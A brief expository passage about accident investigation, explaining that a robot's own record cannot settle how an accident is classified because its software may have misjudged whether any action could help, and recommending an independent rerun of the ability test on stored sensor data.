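The robot's own record is not enough to decide which row of the table a real accident belongs in, because its software may have wrongly predicted that no action would help. The investigator should rerun the ability test on the stored sensor data with different software and a longer list of actions.
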